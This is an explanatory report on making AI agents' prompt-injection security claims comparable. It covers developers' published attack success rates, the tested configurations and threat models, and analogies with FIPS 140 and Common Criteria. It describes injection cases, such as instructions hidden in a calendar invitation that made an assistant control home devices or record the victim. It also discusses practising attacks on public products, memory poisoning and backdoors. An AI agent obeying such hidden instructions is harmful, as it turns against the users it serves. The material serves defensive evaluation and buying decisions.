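# How to state security claims for AI agents so that buyers can compare them

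## What agent security claims say today and why they cannot be compared

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a browser, a shell or an email account, to take actions for a user. Someone who gains control of an agent could make it send a private file to a stranger or delete a company's data. Companies that sell agents therefore publish figures on how well their products resist attack. Buyers usually cannot compare these figures, because each company uses its own tests and its own rules for counting the results.

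### Terms used in security claims

Most of the published figures concern prompt injection, an attack that gets an agent to follow an attacker's instructions. A language model receives its user's request and everything else it reads as text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which instructions it should follow. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user, who types instructions to override the deploying company's rules. In an indirect injection, the attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads while working for someone else. Anthropic lists web pages, embedded documents, advertisements and scripts as possible hiding places. It also notes that an attacker can exploit a browser agent's ability to open web addresses, fill in forms, click buttons and download files.

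Nassi, Cohen and Yair describe an attacker who sends someone a meeting invitation containing instructions. When the victim later asks an assistant built on Google's Gemini model what is on the calendar, the assistant reads the invitation and follows the instructions, switching on an appliance in the victim's home or starting to record the victim over Zoom. The researchers reported the attack to Google, which deployed mitigations. The researchers judged that these could reduce the risk to between very low and medium.

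That short account contains most of a threat model, which is a statement of who the attacker is, what they can reach and know, what they want and how much effort they may put in. Here the attacker is anyone who can send the victim an email or an invitation, and they want to act through the victim's assistant. The account omits only how many invitations they may send.

Testers turn a threat model into scenarios, which are test cases that each combine a user task, an environment and an attacker's goal. An attempt is one run of an attack against one scenario. The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of scenarios, in which the attacker meets the goal. If an attacker makes ten attempts at each of 100 scenarios and succeeds once in each of 30 scenarios and never in the rest, the rate is 3% of attempts but 30% of scenarios.

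When developers publish these rates, they do so in a system card, a document that reports a model's tests and risks at release. OpenAI describes its card for the GPT-5.6 models as a detailed report of its work to understand and mitigate their safety risks before deployment. The developer chooses the tests, runs or commissions them, and decides which results to publish.

### Four developers' disclosures in June 2026

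In June 2026 the technology news outlet VentureBeat published a grid of what four developers had disclosed about prompt injection. The table condenses that grid. A surface is the setting in which an agent encounters untrusted content, and safeguards are protections added around the model, such as classifiers and filters.

| | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Google, Gemini 3 | Meta, Llama |
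|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document | System card, 28 May 2026 | System card, 23 April 2026 | Model card and a separate safety framework report | No system card; documents for its guardrail software |
| Test | Gray Swan's benchmark and attack tool; internal browser test | Internal test with known attacks | None published | AgentDojo, a public benchmark |
| Surfaces | Tool use, coding, computer use, browser | Connectors to other services | None | AgentDojo's agent tasks |
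| Effect of repeated attempts | Yes | No | No | No |
| Headline figure | 31.5% of browser attempts succeeded without safeguards, 0.5% with them | Robustness score of 0.963 | None; a claim of increased resistance | Attack success fell from 17.6% to 1.75% |
| Live attacks by outsiders | One-week paid bounty | None for prompt injection | None found | None found |
| Worse results than before | Acknowledged, with numbers | Score fell from 0.998; not called a regression | No numbers | Not applicable |

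Developers publish their security claims in different places (first row), which affects what a buyer finds. Google listed prompt injection under mitigations in its Gemini 3 documents, and the red teaming (attacks by testers playing the adversary) in its framework report covers other subjects. Meta releases models as downloadable weights and documents its defences in a separate package, LlamaFirewall. A buyer who reads only system cards will find claims from two of the four developers.

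OpenAI and Anthropic tested their products against different kinds of attackers. OpenAI used a fixed attack set, which is a list of known attacks written in advance and run unchanged against every product. Anthropic used adaptive attackers, who change their attacks in response to how the product behaves. For coding, the attacker was Shade, a program from the security firm Gray Swan. For the browser, professional red-teamers attacked 129 environments that Anthropic had kept out of the model's training, with ten attempts at each. Developers have had the chance to prepare for known attacks, so stopping them is weaker evidence that a product can stop new ones.

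The surface affects the result as much as the attacker does. In coding, Shade succeeded against Opus 4.8 on 7.03% of single attempts without safeguards and 2.09% with them. In the browser, it succeeded on 31.5% without safeguards and 0.5% with them. Opus 4.8 was therefore more vulnerable in the browser than in coding without safeguards, but less vulnerable there with them, so an average across the two surfaces would not describe either one.

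The number of attempts also matters, because an attacker who can send one malicious email can send 200. An earlier VentureBeat article gives the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, whose card appeared in February 2026. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. On a graphical system, with extended reasoning on and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases. Anthropic could have taken any figure from 0% to 78.6% from that card and called it the model's attack success rate. The other three developers in the June comparison gave no figures for repeated attempts.

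Meta's headline figure, by contrast, describes two guardrails, a classifier called PromptGuard 2 and an auditing program called AlignmentCheck, which together cut attack success on AgentDojo's 97 tasks by 90%. How much a safeguard helps depends on what it protects and how long the attacker keeps trying, so the 90% may not apply to another agent. Anthropic's safeguards, for example, cut successful attempts by 98% for Opus 4.8 in the browser and by 70% in coding. For Opus 4.6 on the graphical system, they lowered the attack success rate after 200 attempts only from 78.6% to 57.1%, a cut of 27%.

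The last two rows are more about candour than measurement. Anthropic invited outsiders to attack the live model for a week, and it reported that Opus 4.8 had done worse in coding than Opus 4.7. OpenAI printed both its old score and its lower new one but did not point out the drop.

Some of these figures can be compared. Anthropic ran the same browser test on several of its models, and the rate for attempts without safeguards fell from 50.7% for Sonnet 4.6 to 31.5% for Opus 4.8 and 5.9% for Mythos Preview, which was not on general sale at the time. The environments, number of attempts and counting method stayed the same, so the differences can reasonably be attributed to the models. No two developers in the June comparison shared a test in this way.

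### Turning 0.963 into a failure rate

Unlike an attack success rate, OpenAI's robustness score is better when it is higher. Subtracting it from one gives a failure rate, so a score of 0.963 becomes 0.037, or 3.7%, which at least has the same form as Anthropic's percentages.

OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.4 scored 0.998 against known attacks, and its newer model scored 0.963. Subtracting each score from 1 gives failure rates of 0.2% and 3.7%, so the newer model failed about eighteen times as often, although the drop in score looks slight.

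The repair does not make results from different developers comparable. A rate of 3.7% makes GPT-5.5 look more than eight times as safe as Opus 4.8 when compared with Anthropic's 31.5%, but seven times as dangerous when compared with Anthropic's 0.5%. To choose between Anthropic's two figures, a buyer would need to know which safeguards were running in OpenAI's test. Even then, the tests would differ, because OpenAI's used known attacks on connectors and Anthropic's used professional attackers in a browser. It is also unclear whether OpenAI counted attempts or scenarios, because it reports only a single score.

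OpenAI's next set of results suggests that a connectors score is a poor guide to performance on other tests. According to the security company NeuralTrust, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1.000 on connectors and 0.910 on function calling, in which the model calls on outside programs. It therefore failed 0% of the time on one OpenAI test and 9% of the time on another. If the score does not carry over to a neighbouring test by the same developer, there is little reason to expect it to carry over to another company's browser test. Running one product through both companies' tests could produce a conversion factor, but that factor might hold only for that product.

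### What the developers have reported since

OpenAI has changed its reporting the most. In July 2026, it announced in *GPT-Red* (2026) that its latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, meaning that they scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them. It also introduced GPT-Red, a model trained to attack other models. By early August, OpenAI had added further injection results to the GPT-5.6 card. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates for direct attacks and higher ones for attacks through tools and outside content.

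In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) replaced the connectors test and the test for search and function calling with automated attacks built on GPT-Red. It reported that robustness to indirect injection had risen from 96.23% to 99.79%, and that robustness to direct injection had reached 99.99%. The starting figure of 96.23% happens to be almost the same as GPT-5.5's old score of 0.963, so a buyer could easily read the two as one series, although they come from different attacks.

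Some of the 99.79% on the new test may reflect familiarity with one style of attack, because OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red and then measured its resistance to injection with evaluations based on GPT-Red. For its fixed test of jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get forbidden help from the model, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training. It describes no such separation for the injection test.

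The same card also reports an outside test by Gray Swan, which ran 1,810 attacks against a version of Astra with safeguards on, in coding, computer use and tool use. Gray Swan had collected the attacks in its public attack contests earlier in 2026. The estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's card therefore gives failure rates of 0.21% and 8.5% for the same model, a fortyfold difference. Both may be accurate, since the first is an average over single queries and the second allows the attacker 15 tries with different attacks.

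OpenAI's later cards continue the pattern unevenly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October card for two other models in the GPT-6 family, includes a section on prompt injection. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that Sol scored 99.99% against direct attacks and 97.13% against indirect ones. The indirect score, which means a failure rate near 3%, matters more to someone buying an agent that reads strangers' web pages. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the seven points at the top of that card, none of which concerns prompt injection, though the opening overview for GPT-6 Astra had covered it. One point reports that jailbreak resistance had regressed before OpenAI adjusted the models. Jailbreaks are a different attack, but the regression is a reason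 not to assume that September's injection figures still hold for the November models.

Anthropic still uses its browser test, and its models now do much better on it. The Decoder reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of the 129 browser scenarios. It adds that Anthropic's claim of near immunity applies to Anthropic's own software, so a customer who builds a different agent on the same model cannot assume the same result. In Gray Swan's test of indirect injection, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8, 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 2.8% for Fable 5.

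Anthropic's later cards still treat prompt injection separately. The September card for Mythos 5.1 lists robustness to prompt injection among its tests of agents, and the November card also has a section on it, according to the contents list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two products as one underlying model with different safeguards, so naming the underlying model no longer identifies the product.

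Gray Swan's test comes closest to a shared measure. OpenAI reports an attack success rate of 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic reports 2.0% for Opus 5, both after 15 attempts. These figures mean that Opus 5 is about four times as resistant only if Gray Swan used the same list of attacks on both models, with comparable safeguards running and the same judge, meaning the person, program or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. OpenAI's run also left out the browser, where Opus 4.8 had been weakest without safeguards. Even so, these two claims are much closer to being comparable than 0.963 and 31.5% are, and a few more published details could make them comparable.

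Google does measure attack success. Its paper *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes an attacker who must extract a user's sensitive information without knowing the conversation that contains it. In one method, the attacker's model proposes injections and revises them using scores returned by the target system. Google then measures the success rate over many conversations. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that training Gemini on attacks of this kind had significantly lowered the rate. Google has also described the layers of defence in its Workspace office software. VentureBeat's complaint about Gemini 3 was therefore about publication, since Google had the means to produce a rate for each surface but did not publish one where buyers look.

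Even figures from the same developer need to be compared with care. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions of those models, so they may differ from the figures published at launch.

### What happens in a market without comparable claims

George Akerlof's 1970 paper "The Market for 'Lemons'" explains the economic cost of this kind of ignorance, with used cars as its main example. Suppose that cars are worth between nothing and $2,000 to their owners, spread evenly over that range, and that every car is worth 50% more to a buyer. All of them should change hands, but buyers cannot observe quality. At a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at $1,000 or less will sell. Those cars are worth $500 on average to their owners and $750 to a buyer, so buyers will not pay $1,000.

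Lowering the price does not help. At any price *p* up to $2,000, the average car on offer is worth *p*/2 to its owner and 1.5 × *p*/2 = 0.75*p* to a buyer, which is less than *p*. With each price cut, the owners of the best remaining cars withdraw them, and in this extreme case no car sells.

Ross Anderson applied the idea to computer security in a 2001 paper, "Why Information Security Is Hard". Customers cannot tell secure software from insecure software, so they will not pay more for security, and a vendor who spends on it is at a disadvantage against one who does not. Sellers of agents face the same pressure. Suppose one company pays for safeguards that cut the success rate of browser attacks from 30% to 1%, while a competitor pays for none and advertises 99% robustness against a list of old attacks. Their claims will look alike to buyers, and the competitor can charge less.

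Akerlof's used-car model fits AI agents imperfectly. His car owner knows what the car is worth, but an AI developer knows only what its own tests have found. Buyers of agents can also run attacks themselves before signing, as VentureBeat recommends, although each buyer then pays separately for much the same information. The argument is also theoretical, since system cards contain no evidence of what buyers paid or why.

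A serious objection to more disclosure as a remedy is that publishing bad numbers can punish the most open seller. VentureBeat found that Anthropic's 31.5% was the highest injection figure any frontier developer had published that spring. It conceded that the figure looked like a liability but argued that the openness behind it was a strength. A purchasing department that ranks products by their worst published number would put Opus 4.8 last and might never count Google's silence against Gemini. Anthropic's easiest response would be to stop publishing the rate without safeguards and advertise only the 0.5%, which would leave buyers knowing less than before.

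The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued in separate 1981 papers that sellers will disclose their products' quality voluntarily if buyers treat silence as bad news. The seller with the best product gains by disclosing. The second-best seller must then disclose too, to avoid being taken for one of the rest, and so on until only the worst seller has a reason to keep quiet. The argument assumes that sellers have the information, that they cannot lie about it, and that buyers read every disclosure on the same scale. Agent security claims fail the last condition, so a seller can choose an easy test, publish a high score, and avoid the suspicion that silence would bring.

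Events since June give the objection only limited support. OpenAI published more about prompt injection in its September card than it had in April, including a figure from an outside tester, and Anthropic kept reporting on the subject. It is unknown whether pressure from buyers caused any of this. VentureBeat advises buyers to treat a surface with no published rate as untested and to send every vendor the same grid to complete. Buyers can then see where a vendor left a cell empty that its competitors filled in.

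## Naming the exact product and configuration that was tested

A security claim has to identify what the testers attacked, and a model's name is not enough. A developer can sell the same model weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds, in a browser extension, in a coding tool or through an API, which lets a customer's own software send requests to the model. Each product adds different instructions, tools, permissions and safeguards, and these affect whether an attack works. The tested configuration is the exact combination of weights and additions that the testers attacked.

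### One model, six browser results

The two browser rates for Claude Opus 4.8, 31.5% and 0.5%, came from runs with the model's "thinking" switched on, so it wrote out its reasoning before acting. The table also includes results with thinking off and results from a later test with stronger safeguards. The first four rows come from Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8, and the last two from its card for Opus 5.

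| Configuration of Opus 4.8 in the browser | Successful attempts | Environments with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards, thinking on | 31.5% | 81 of 129 |
| No safeguards, thinking off | 17.8% | 60 of 129 |
| Safeguards at release, thinking on | 0.5% | 5 of 129 |
| Safeguards at release, thinking off | 0.0% | 0 of 129 |
| "Auto mode" safeguards, thinking on | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| "Auto mode" safeguards, thinking off | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |

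Which row applies depends on what the customer buys. According to VentureBeat, the 0.5% figure applies to Claude in Chrome, a browser extension, and Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, while API customers get the model without those safeguards. VentureBeat advises buyers to ask the vendor to confirm in writing which number their integration gets. For an API customer, 31.5% is the more relevant figure, though a customer who writes careless instructions or grants wide permissions could do worse, and one who adds good filters could do better.

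Even customers who use Opus 5 in Anthropic's own product, Cowork, will find no rate for their configuration in the Opus 5 card's browser table if auto mode is off. Cowork always runs probes, which are small detectors that flag incoming content that looks like an injected instruction. Auto mode adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions by the agent. In the card, Anthropic compared the bare model with auto mode but did not include probes alone.

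The effect of thinking is hard to predict. Without safeguards, switching it off nearly halved the attack success rate for Opus 4.8 in the browser but raised it from 7.03% to 17.44% in coding. The effects were reversed but small for Opus 5, where the rate rose from 3.70% to 4.30% in the browser and fell from 0.56% to 0.41% in coding. VentureBeat reported that the browser rate for Opus 4.8 drops to zero with thinking off, but this is true only with safeguards on. An API customer without those safeguards who switched thinking off for that reason would be relying on a result from a different configuration.

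*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, doubts that safeguards make up for the model's weaker resistance, because they are "a deployment-level patch". The critique is correct for someone building on the API, but Claude in Chrome includes the safeguards, so the rate with safeguards is the right one for its buyers.

Claims about a model, a product and an API need separate labels. A model claim describes the weights without safeguards, in a test setup that the developer specifies. A product claim describes what customers get when they install the product and keep its default settings. An API claim describes what the customer's software receives, including the effects of any filters the developer runs on its servers.

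In Gray Swan's results for 15 attempts, the 2.0% for Opus 5 describes the model without safeguards, whereas the 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra describes a version with them. The safeguards should favour Astra, so they cannot explain Opus 5's better result. But the attacks also differed, with 1,130 in Anthropic's comparison and 1,810 in OpenAI's. GPT-5.6 Sol's result is 20.0% in Anthropic's card and 27.0% in OpenAI's. Anthropic tested its competitors' models through their public endpoints, which it says "may or may not include additional safeguards". A buyer therefore cannot tell how much of the gap comes from the attacks and how much from the configuration.

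### The fields that fix a configuration

Seven fields are enough to identify most agents.

| Field | What the claim should state | What a change could do |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and date | The exact version, its release date and any other model that handles some of the requests | A new version can be weaker than the old one, and a second model brings its own weaknesses |
| Safeguards | The name and version of each, and whether it is on by default | Removing or replacing one can change the rate many times over |
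| Reasoning setting | On or off, and the level of effort | The rate can move in either direction, depending on the model and surface |
| System prompt | The standing instructions that the deploying company gives the model | Deleting a warning about outside content could make attacks easier |
| Tools and permissions | Each tool and account, and what the agent may read, change or send | A new tool can give attackers another place to hide instructions or another way to do harm |
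| Human confirmation | Which actions wait for a person's approval | An attack that an approval step stops can succeed once the user turns the step off |
| Memory | What the agent keeps between sessions, and whether testers cleared it | A stored instruction could take effect days later, which a test with empty memory would miss |

A product can use more than one model, which complicates the first field. For some of its tests, Anthropic ran Opus 5 with classifiers that pass certain requests to Opus 4.8. In browser tests without safeguards, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded more than eight times as often as attacks on Opus 5. If an attacker could trigger the switch, Opus 4.8's higher rate would apply to a product that carries Opus 5's name.

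"With safeguards" is also too vague unless the claim names the version of the safeguards. Anthropic tested three configurations of Opus 4.5 in the browser against an attacker with 100 attempts per environment. The attack success rate was 8.0% for the model alone, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with the improved ones. The old safeguards stopped 5% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded and the improved ones stopped more than 80%, yet a vendor could truthfully have described either version as "protected".

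System prompts and related instructions can change while a product keeps its name. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, used to attach a reminder to files it opened, telling the model to consider whether the contents were malicious. Anthropic later removed the reminder because tests no longer showed a benefit. A customer who tested Claude Code before the change would have tested a slightly different product. Developers who don't want attackers to read their full system prompt could instead publish a hash, a short code computed from the text that changes whenever the text does.

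Confirmation steps affect how testers count successful attacks as well as how they describe the configuration. Suppose an injected instruction leads an agent to prepare a payment, and the product then asks the user to approve it. The attacker has controlled the agent but does not yet have the money. Testers should record both facts, because some users approve every request out of habit and others turn off approval requests.

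No vendor can test every combination. Even if each of the seven fields had only two values, there would be 2⁷ = 128 configurations, each needing its own set of attacks. A workable minimum is to test two configurations, the product as shipped and the least protected version a customer can create by changing its settings. The second result matters most to companies whose employees control their own settings.

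### What a FIPS 140 certificate covers

Buyers of encryption products have long been able to check exactly what a laboratory tested. FIPS 140 is a US government standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and generates keys. The current version, FIPS 140-3, takes its requirements from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790 (Federal Register, 2019). Independent laboratories test each module, and a programme that NIST, the US standards agency, runs jointly with Canada reviews the results (NIST, *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*). A certificate matters to sellers because, for federal agencies, NIST treats data encrypted by an unvalidated module as unprotected.

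Every FIPS 140-3 certificate applies to a module with a defined boundary. 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) explains that the laboratory examines only what is inside the boundary, not the application that calls the module or the people who manage its keys. Vendors have some choice about where to draw the boundary. wolfSSL says in *wolfCrypt FIPS 140-3 available now* that it included only the cryptographic algorithms, so that customers can update the surrounding network code without affecting the validated part.

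Agent developers can make a security claim about the model alone or about the whole product. A claim about the whole product is more useful to a buyer, because attackers reach the model through the product and a claim about the model alone gives little information about how the product will behave. However, a product claim goes out of date sooner, because changes to the product can invalidate it without affecting a claim about the model.

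Certificates name the exact versions and test environments. NIST's *Certificate #4282* covers versions 3.0.8 and 3.0.9 of a module from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. It lists twelve tested configurations, each with an operating system, computer and processor. Debian 11.5 on a Dell Inspiron 7591 laptop is listed twice, once with the processor's cryptographic acceleration and once without it. The equivalent for an agent would be separate entries for thinking on and thinking off.

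A buyer also has to check that the product contains the validated version and that the certificate covers the operation they need. *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026) found that 23 of 854 FIPS 140-3 records covered either of two algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. It also describes applications with a built-in copy of OpenSSL. Updating OpenSSL on the computer doesn't update that copy, so the customer has to get a new build from the application's manufacturer. Similarly, an agent vendor can keep using an old model version after the model's developer has released a safer one.

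The public security policy tells users how to set up the module. Many certificates carry the caveat "When operated in approved mode", meaning that the validation applies only while the module runs in the mode the policy describes. NIST's *Caveats* describes a stricter condition for some modules, which do not count as validated at all unless they are installed and configured as required. An agent claim could work the same way, with a public list of settings and a statement that the published rate no longer applies if the customer changes them.

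Customers do not always follow a published policy. 808bits reports a sales engineer's estimate that over 90% of one vendor's customers who bought FIPS-enabled hardware ran it with FIPS mode off. This is one person's remark about one company, but agent users have a similar incentive when they tire of approval requests and can switch them off.

FIPS 140 has four levels. Level 1 sets basic requirements and suits ordinary software. Level 2 adds seals or other features that reveal tampering, and requires operators to log in by role. At level 3 the module must respond to tampering, for example by erasing its keys, and identify each operator individually. Level 4 requires protection on all sides and against extreme temperatures and voltages. The overall level is the lowest that the module reaches in any applicable area. NIST's *Certificate #4985*, for a newer OpenSSL module, therefore gives an overall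 level of 1 even though the module reached level 3 for life-cycle assurance, which covers development and maintenance. The lowest score would suit agents better than an average, because an attacker can choose the weakest surface.

To validate a module, a laboratory first checks that the module's version of an algorithm gives correct results, and the algorithm receives its own certificate. The module must then meet further requirements, such as controlling access to keys and testing itself at startup. NIST's *Validated Modules* warns that algorithm certificates alone do not satisfy FIPS 140. Meta's published result for its guardrails resembles an algorithm certificate because it covers two components and not a finished product.

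Anyone can look up a certificate in NIST's public database. NIST recommends asking the vendor for a signed letter that gives the certificate number, then comparing the letter with the database entry. NIST says that if the two disagree, the vendor is not offering a validated solution. Buyers of AI agents can ask for such a letter, as VentureBeat suggests, but they have no public register to check it against.

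The database also shows whether a certificate is still current. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* set 22 September 2026 as the date when all certificates under the older FIPS 140-2 would be on the historical list. The move has taken effect. For example, NIST's *Certificate #4811*, for another OpenSSL module, is now listed as "Historical" because of sunsetting. Federal agencies should not put modules with historical certificates in new systems, but may keep using them in existing ones after judging the risk. If a certificate is revoked instead, the vendor may no longer cite it as evidence of compliance.

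### "Validated", "compliant" and "inside"

Sellers have an incentive to claim more than a certificate covers, so NIST defines the common phrases. A "FIPS 140-3 validated" product has been through laboratory testing and government review, and has a certificate number. "FIPS 140-3 compliant" means the vendor believes its product meets the requirements but has not put it through validation. "FIPS 140-3 Inside" means the product contains a validated module, but NIST gives no assurance that the product uses the module correctly. "Uses FIPS algorithms" is a weaker claim, because it describes neither a validated module nor a validated product.

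NIST's *Use of FIPS 140-3 or FIPS 140-2 Logo and Phrases* requires a certificate number wherever the logo appears in marketing, but sellers still use the terms loosely in their announcements. UD info (2026) said in a headline that its solid-state drives had achieved FIPS 140-3 validation, but in the first sentence below it attributed the validation to the cryptographic module inside them. Ishikiriyama (2026), in *rsync is now FIPS 140-3 Tested & Available with wolfCrypt FIPS*, called a file-copying program "FIPS 140-3 Tested" because it works with a separate wolfSSL module. "Tested" is not one of NIST's terms, and a hurried buyer could easily take it to mean "validated".

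The same shift from part to whole happens with agents. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* credits the model in its headline with a result of zero successful attacks, which Anthropic obtained in Cowork with auto mode on. Without safeguards, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 11 of the 129 environments. Another company could easily lose the article's caveat about Anthropic's own software by writing "powered by Opus 5" on its sales page and putting the zero beside it.

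Fixed phrases would help here too. A vendor could reserve "tested" for the exact configuration that testers attacked, and give the report's number and date. For a product built on someone else's model, it could write "contains Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic tested in Claude Cowork with auto mode on". "Designed to resist prompt injection" would mean only that the vendor believes the claim, as "compliant" does in cryptography. NIST can enforce its terms because it owns the logo and can withdraw permission to use it. No equivalent body controls the wording of agent claims, so for now buyers would have to write the definitions into their contracts.

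### Where the comparison with cryptography fails

The standard encryption algorithm AES has exactly one correct output for a given key and block of data, so a laboratory can test an encryption module by running it on a set of inputs and comparing its outputs with the correct ones. A module that passes is very likely to handle other inputs correctly too, because it applies the same fixed procedure to all of them.

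Testers can judge a single attack on an agent without much difficulty. In Anthropic's browser test, a program checked whether each injection had achieved its goal, which is often as clear as whether a file reached the attacker. But testers have no set of attacks that can represent all the others. Attackers can phrase an instruction in endless ways, and an agent that resists a thousand of them may follow the next. It may also resist an attack nine times and fail on the tenth, since a model's output can vary even when the input is the same. An agent tester can therefore report only how often particular attackers succeed, rather than give a pass as a FIPS laboratory can.

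Cryptography has a milder version of this problem where modules must make random choices. 808bits lists several validated products with serious flaws, including ROCA, a weakness in how some chips generated keys. Each key worked normally, but the chips chose the underlying prime numbers in a pattern that let attackers work out the secret key from the public one. Checking that the keys worked would not have revealed the pattern, because there is no single correct key to compare them with.

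The lack of right answers also limits what a tester can infer from one configuration about another. NIST lets vendors move a validated software module to a similar operating environment under set conditions and keep the validation, since the same calculation should give the same output there. Testers have no such assurance with agents. Switching off thinking in Opus 4.8 more than doubled the success rate in coding without changing the weights, so a vendor that changes any of the seven fields should repeat the test before quoting the old figure.

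## Stating the threat model and how much effort the attacker may spend

Two testers can attack the same configuration and report very different attack success rates if one gives the attacker more resources. With Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical system, the number of attempts alone made a large difference. Security claims are therefore comparable only if each includes a threat model precise enough for a second tester to recreate the same attacker.

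### What an agent's threat model has to state

Six items cover most of what the second tester would need. The examples in the table come from an invented test of a browser agent that shops for its user.

| Item | What the claim should state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Placement | Which content the attacker can write or change | Reviews and listings on public shopping sites, but not the sites' own code |
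| Knowledge | What the attacker knows about the product and the user | Public documentation, but not the system prompt or the user's request |
| Feedback | What the attacker sees after an attempt | Everything on the attacker's own account, nothing on the victim's |
| Tries | How many practice runs and how many live attempts | 5,000 practice runs, then 10 live attempts per scenario |
| Goal | What has to happen for the attack to count as a success | The agent sends the user's home address to the attacker |
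| Exclusions | Which attackers the testers left out | Malicious users, poisoned tools, compromised suppliers |

Where an attacker can place text determines how much of what the agent reads they control. Someone who posts a product review controls a few sentences among other people's text, while the website's owner can fill a whole page and hide instructions where no human visitor would see them. Attackers can also target what the agent stores. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), an issue brief from an association of AI developers, describes memory poisoning, in which an attacker gradually alters an agent's memory and so changes its behaviour over the long term. If testers clear the memory between attempts, the claim should list this attack as excluded.

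Knowing the user's task helps an attacker because an injected instruction is harder to spot when it looks like part of the job. For example, an attacker who knows that the agent is comparing prices can write a fake "checkout step". Without that knowledge, the attacker has to write an instruction that would work in any conversation, which is harder. Google chose this harder case for its own tests.

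A claim can easily understate how much feedback the attacker gets and how many tries the attacker has. In most indirect injections the attacker cannot see the victim's screen, so a vendor can truthfully call the attacker blind. But if the product is on public sale, the attacker can open an account, practice until an attack works, and send the victim only that version. "One attempt" then means one live attempt after perhaps thousands of practice runs, and the claim should give both numbers. Outsiders cannot practice as easily on an agent that a bank has built for its own staff, so a test without practice runs may be fair for that agent.

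Testers should set the attacker's goal before they start. Getting an agent to open a link is usually easier than getting it to move money past an approval step. An attacker who may count any of ten outcomes as a success will also succeed more often than one who needs a particular outcome. Chouldechova and colleagues treat the whole threat model as a probability distribution, which matters mainly for how the success rate is calculated.

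Exclusions need the most care, because a vendor can improve its figures by leaving out difficult attackers. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) covers several security risks that come from the model inside an agent: attacks through hostile data during training or use, backdoors deliberately placed in a model, and harmful behaviour by a model that nobody has tampered with. A rate for indirect injection covers only a small part of that range.

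Security claims commonly exclude three threats, and each exclusion should be stated on its own line. A malicious user types the attack directly. A poisoned tool returns hostile content to the agent, and it can also run hostile code on the customer's machine. A compromised supplier may have altered the model, its training data or a piece of software before the vendor received it. The Frontier Model Forum divides responsibility for agent security among model developers, deployers, tool providers, outside services and users, so a vendor can reasonably exclude an attacker whom another party is better placed to stop, provided the claim names that party. Whether an exclusion is reasonable also depends on the product. Excluding malicious users makes sense for a personal assistant, but not for a customer service agent open to the public, where every user is a stranger and malicious users are the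 main threat.

### How Common Criteria sets out the same information

Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as operating systems, smart cards and printers. Independent laboratories do the evaluations, and the vendor usually pays. The standard has the most developed vocabulary for stating what a product should withstand, and vendors must use that vocabulary before testing starts.

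An evaluation begins with the *target of evaluation*, the product or part of a product that the laboratory will examine. It serves the same purpose as the boundary in FIPS 140. The vendor of a browser agent could choose the whole service, or only the component that asks the user to approve payments.

The vendor then writes a *Security Target* for that product. This document sets out the threats the product should counter and the assumptions made about its surroundings, such as who administers it and which networks it connects to. The vendor derives security objectives from these threats and assumptions, and divides them between the product and its environment. This division matters to buyers because they have to meet the objectives assigned to the environment.

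The Security Target also contains two sets of requirements. Functional requirements describe what the product must do, such as identify its users, control access to files or keep a log. Vendors normally take them from the catalogue in Part 2 of the standard, which ISO (2026) reissued in May. Assurance requirements describe the evidence that the product does this: design documents, the developer's own tests, checks on how the developer handles its code, and attacks by the evaluators. For the browser agent, "the agent sends no payment without the user's approval" would be a functional requirement. Having an evaluator spend a week trying to get a payment through without approval would be part of meeting an assurance requirement.

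If each vendor wrote its Security Target from scratch, certificates would be as hard to compare as system cards. A *Protection Profile* addresses this by providing what the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* page describes as the baseline set of security requirements for a class of technology. The page recommends that system designers match their needs to an existing profile. A vendor whose Security Target conforms to a profile has accepted threats and assumptions that other people wrote, often before the vendor's product existed.

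The best-known part of a certificate is its *evaluation assurance level*, from EAL1 to EAL7. Each level is a package of assurance requirements. At EAL1 the evaluators test the product against its documentation and search for publicly known weaknesses. By EAL4 they also examine the design and part of the source code, and at EAL7 the developer must supply formal, mathematical descriptions of the design. A higher level means that the evaluators examined the product more thoroughly and assumed a more capable attacker. It doesn't mean that the product has more protections, or that its protections cover the threats a particular buyer faces.

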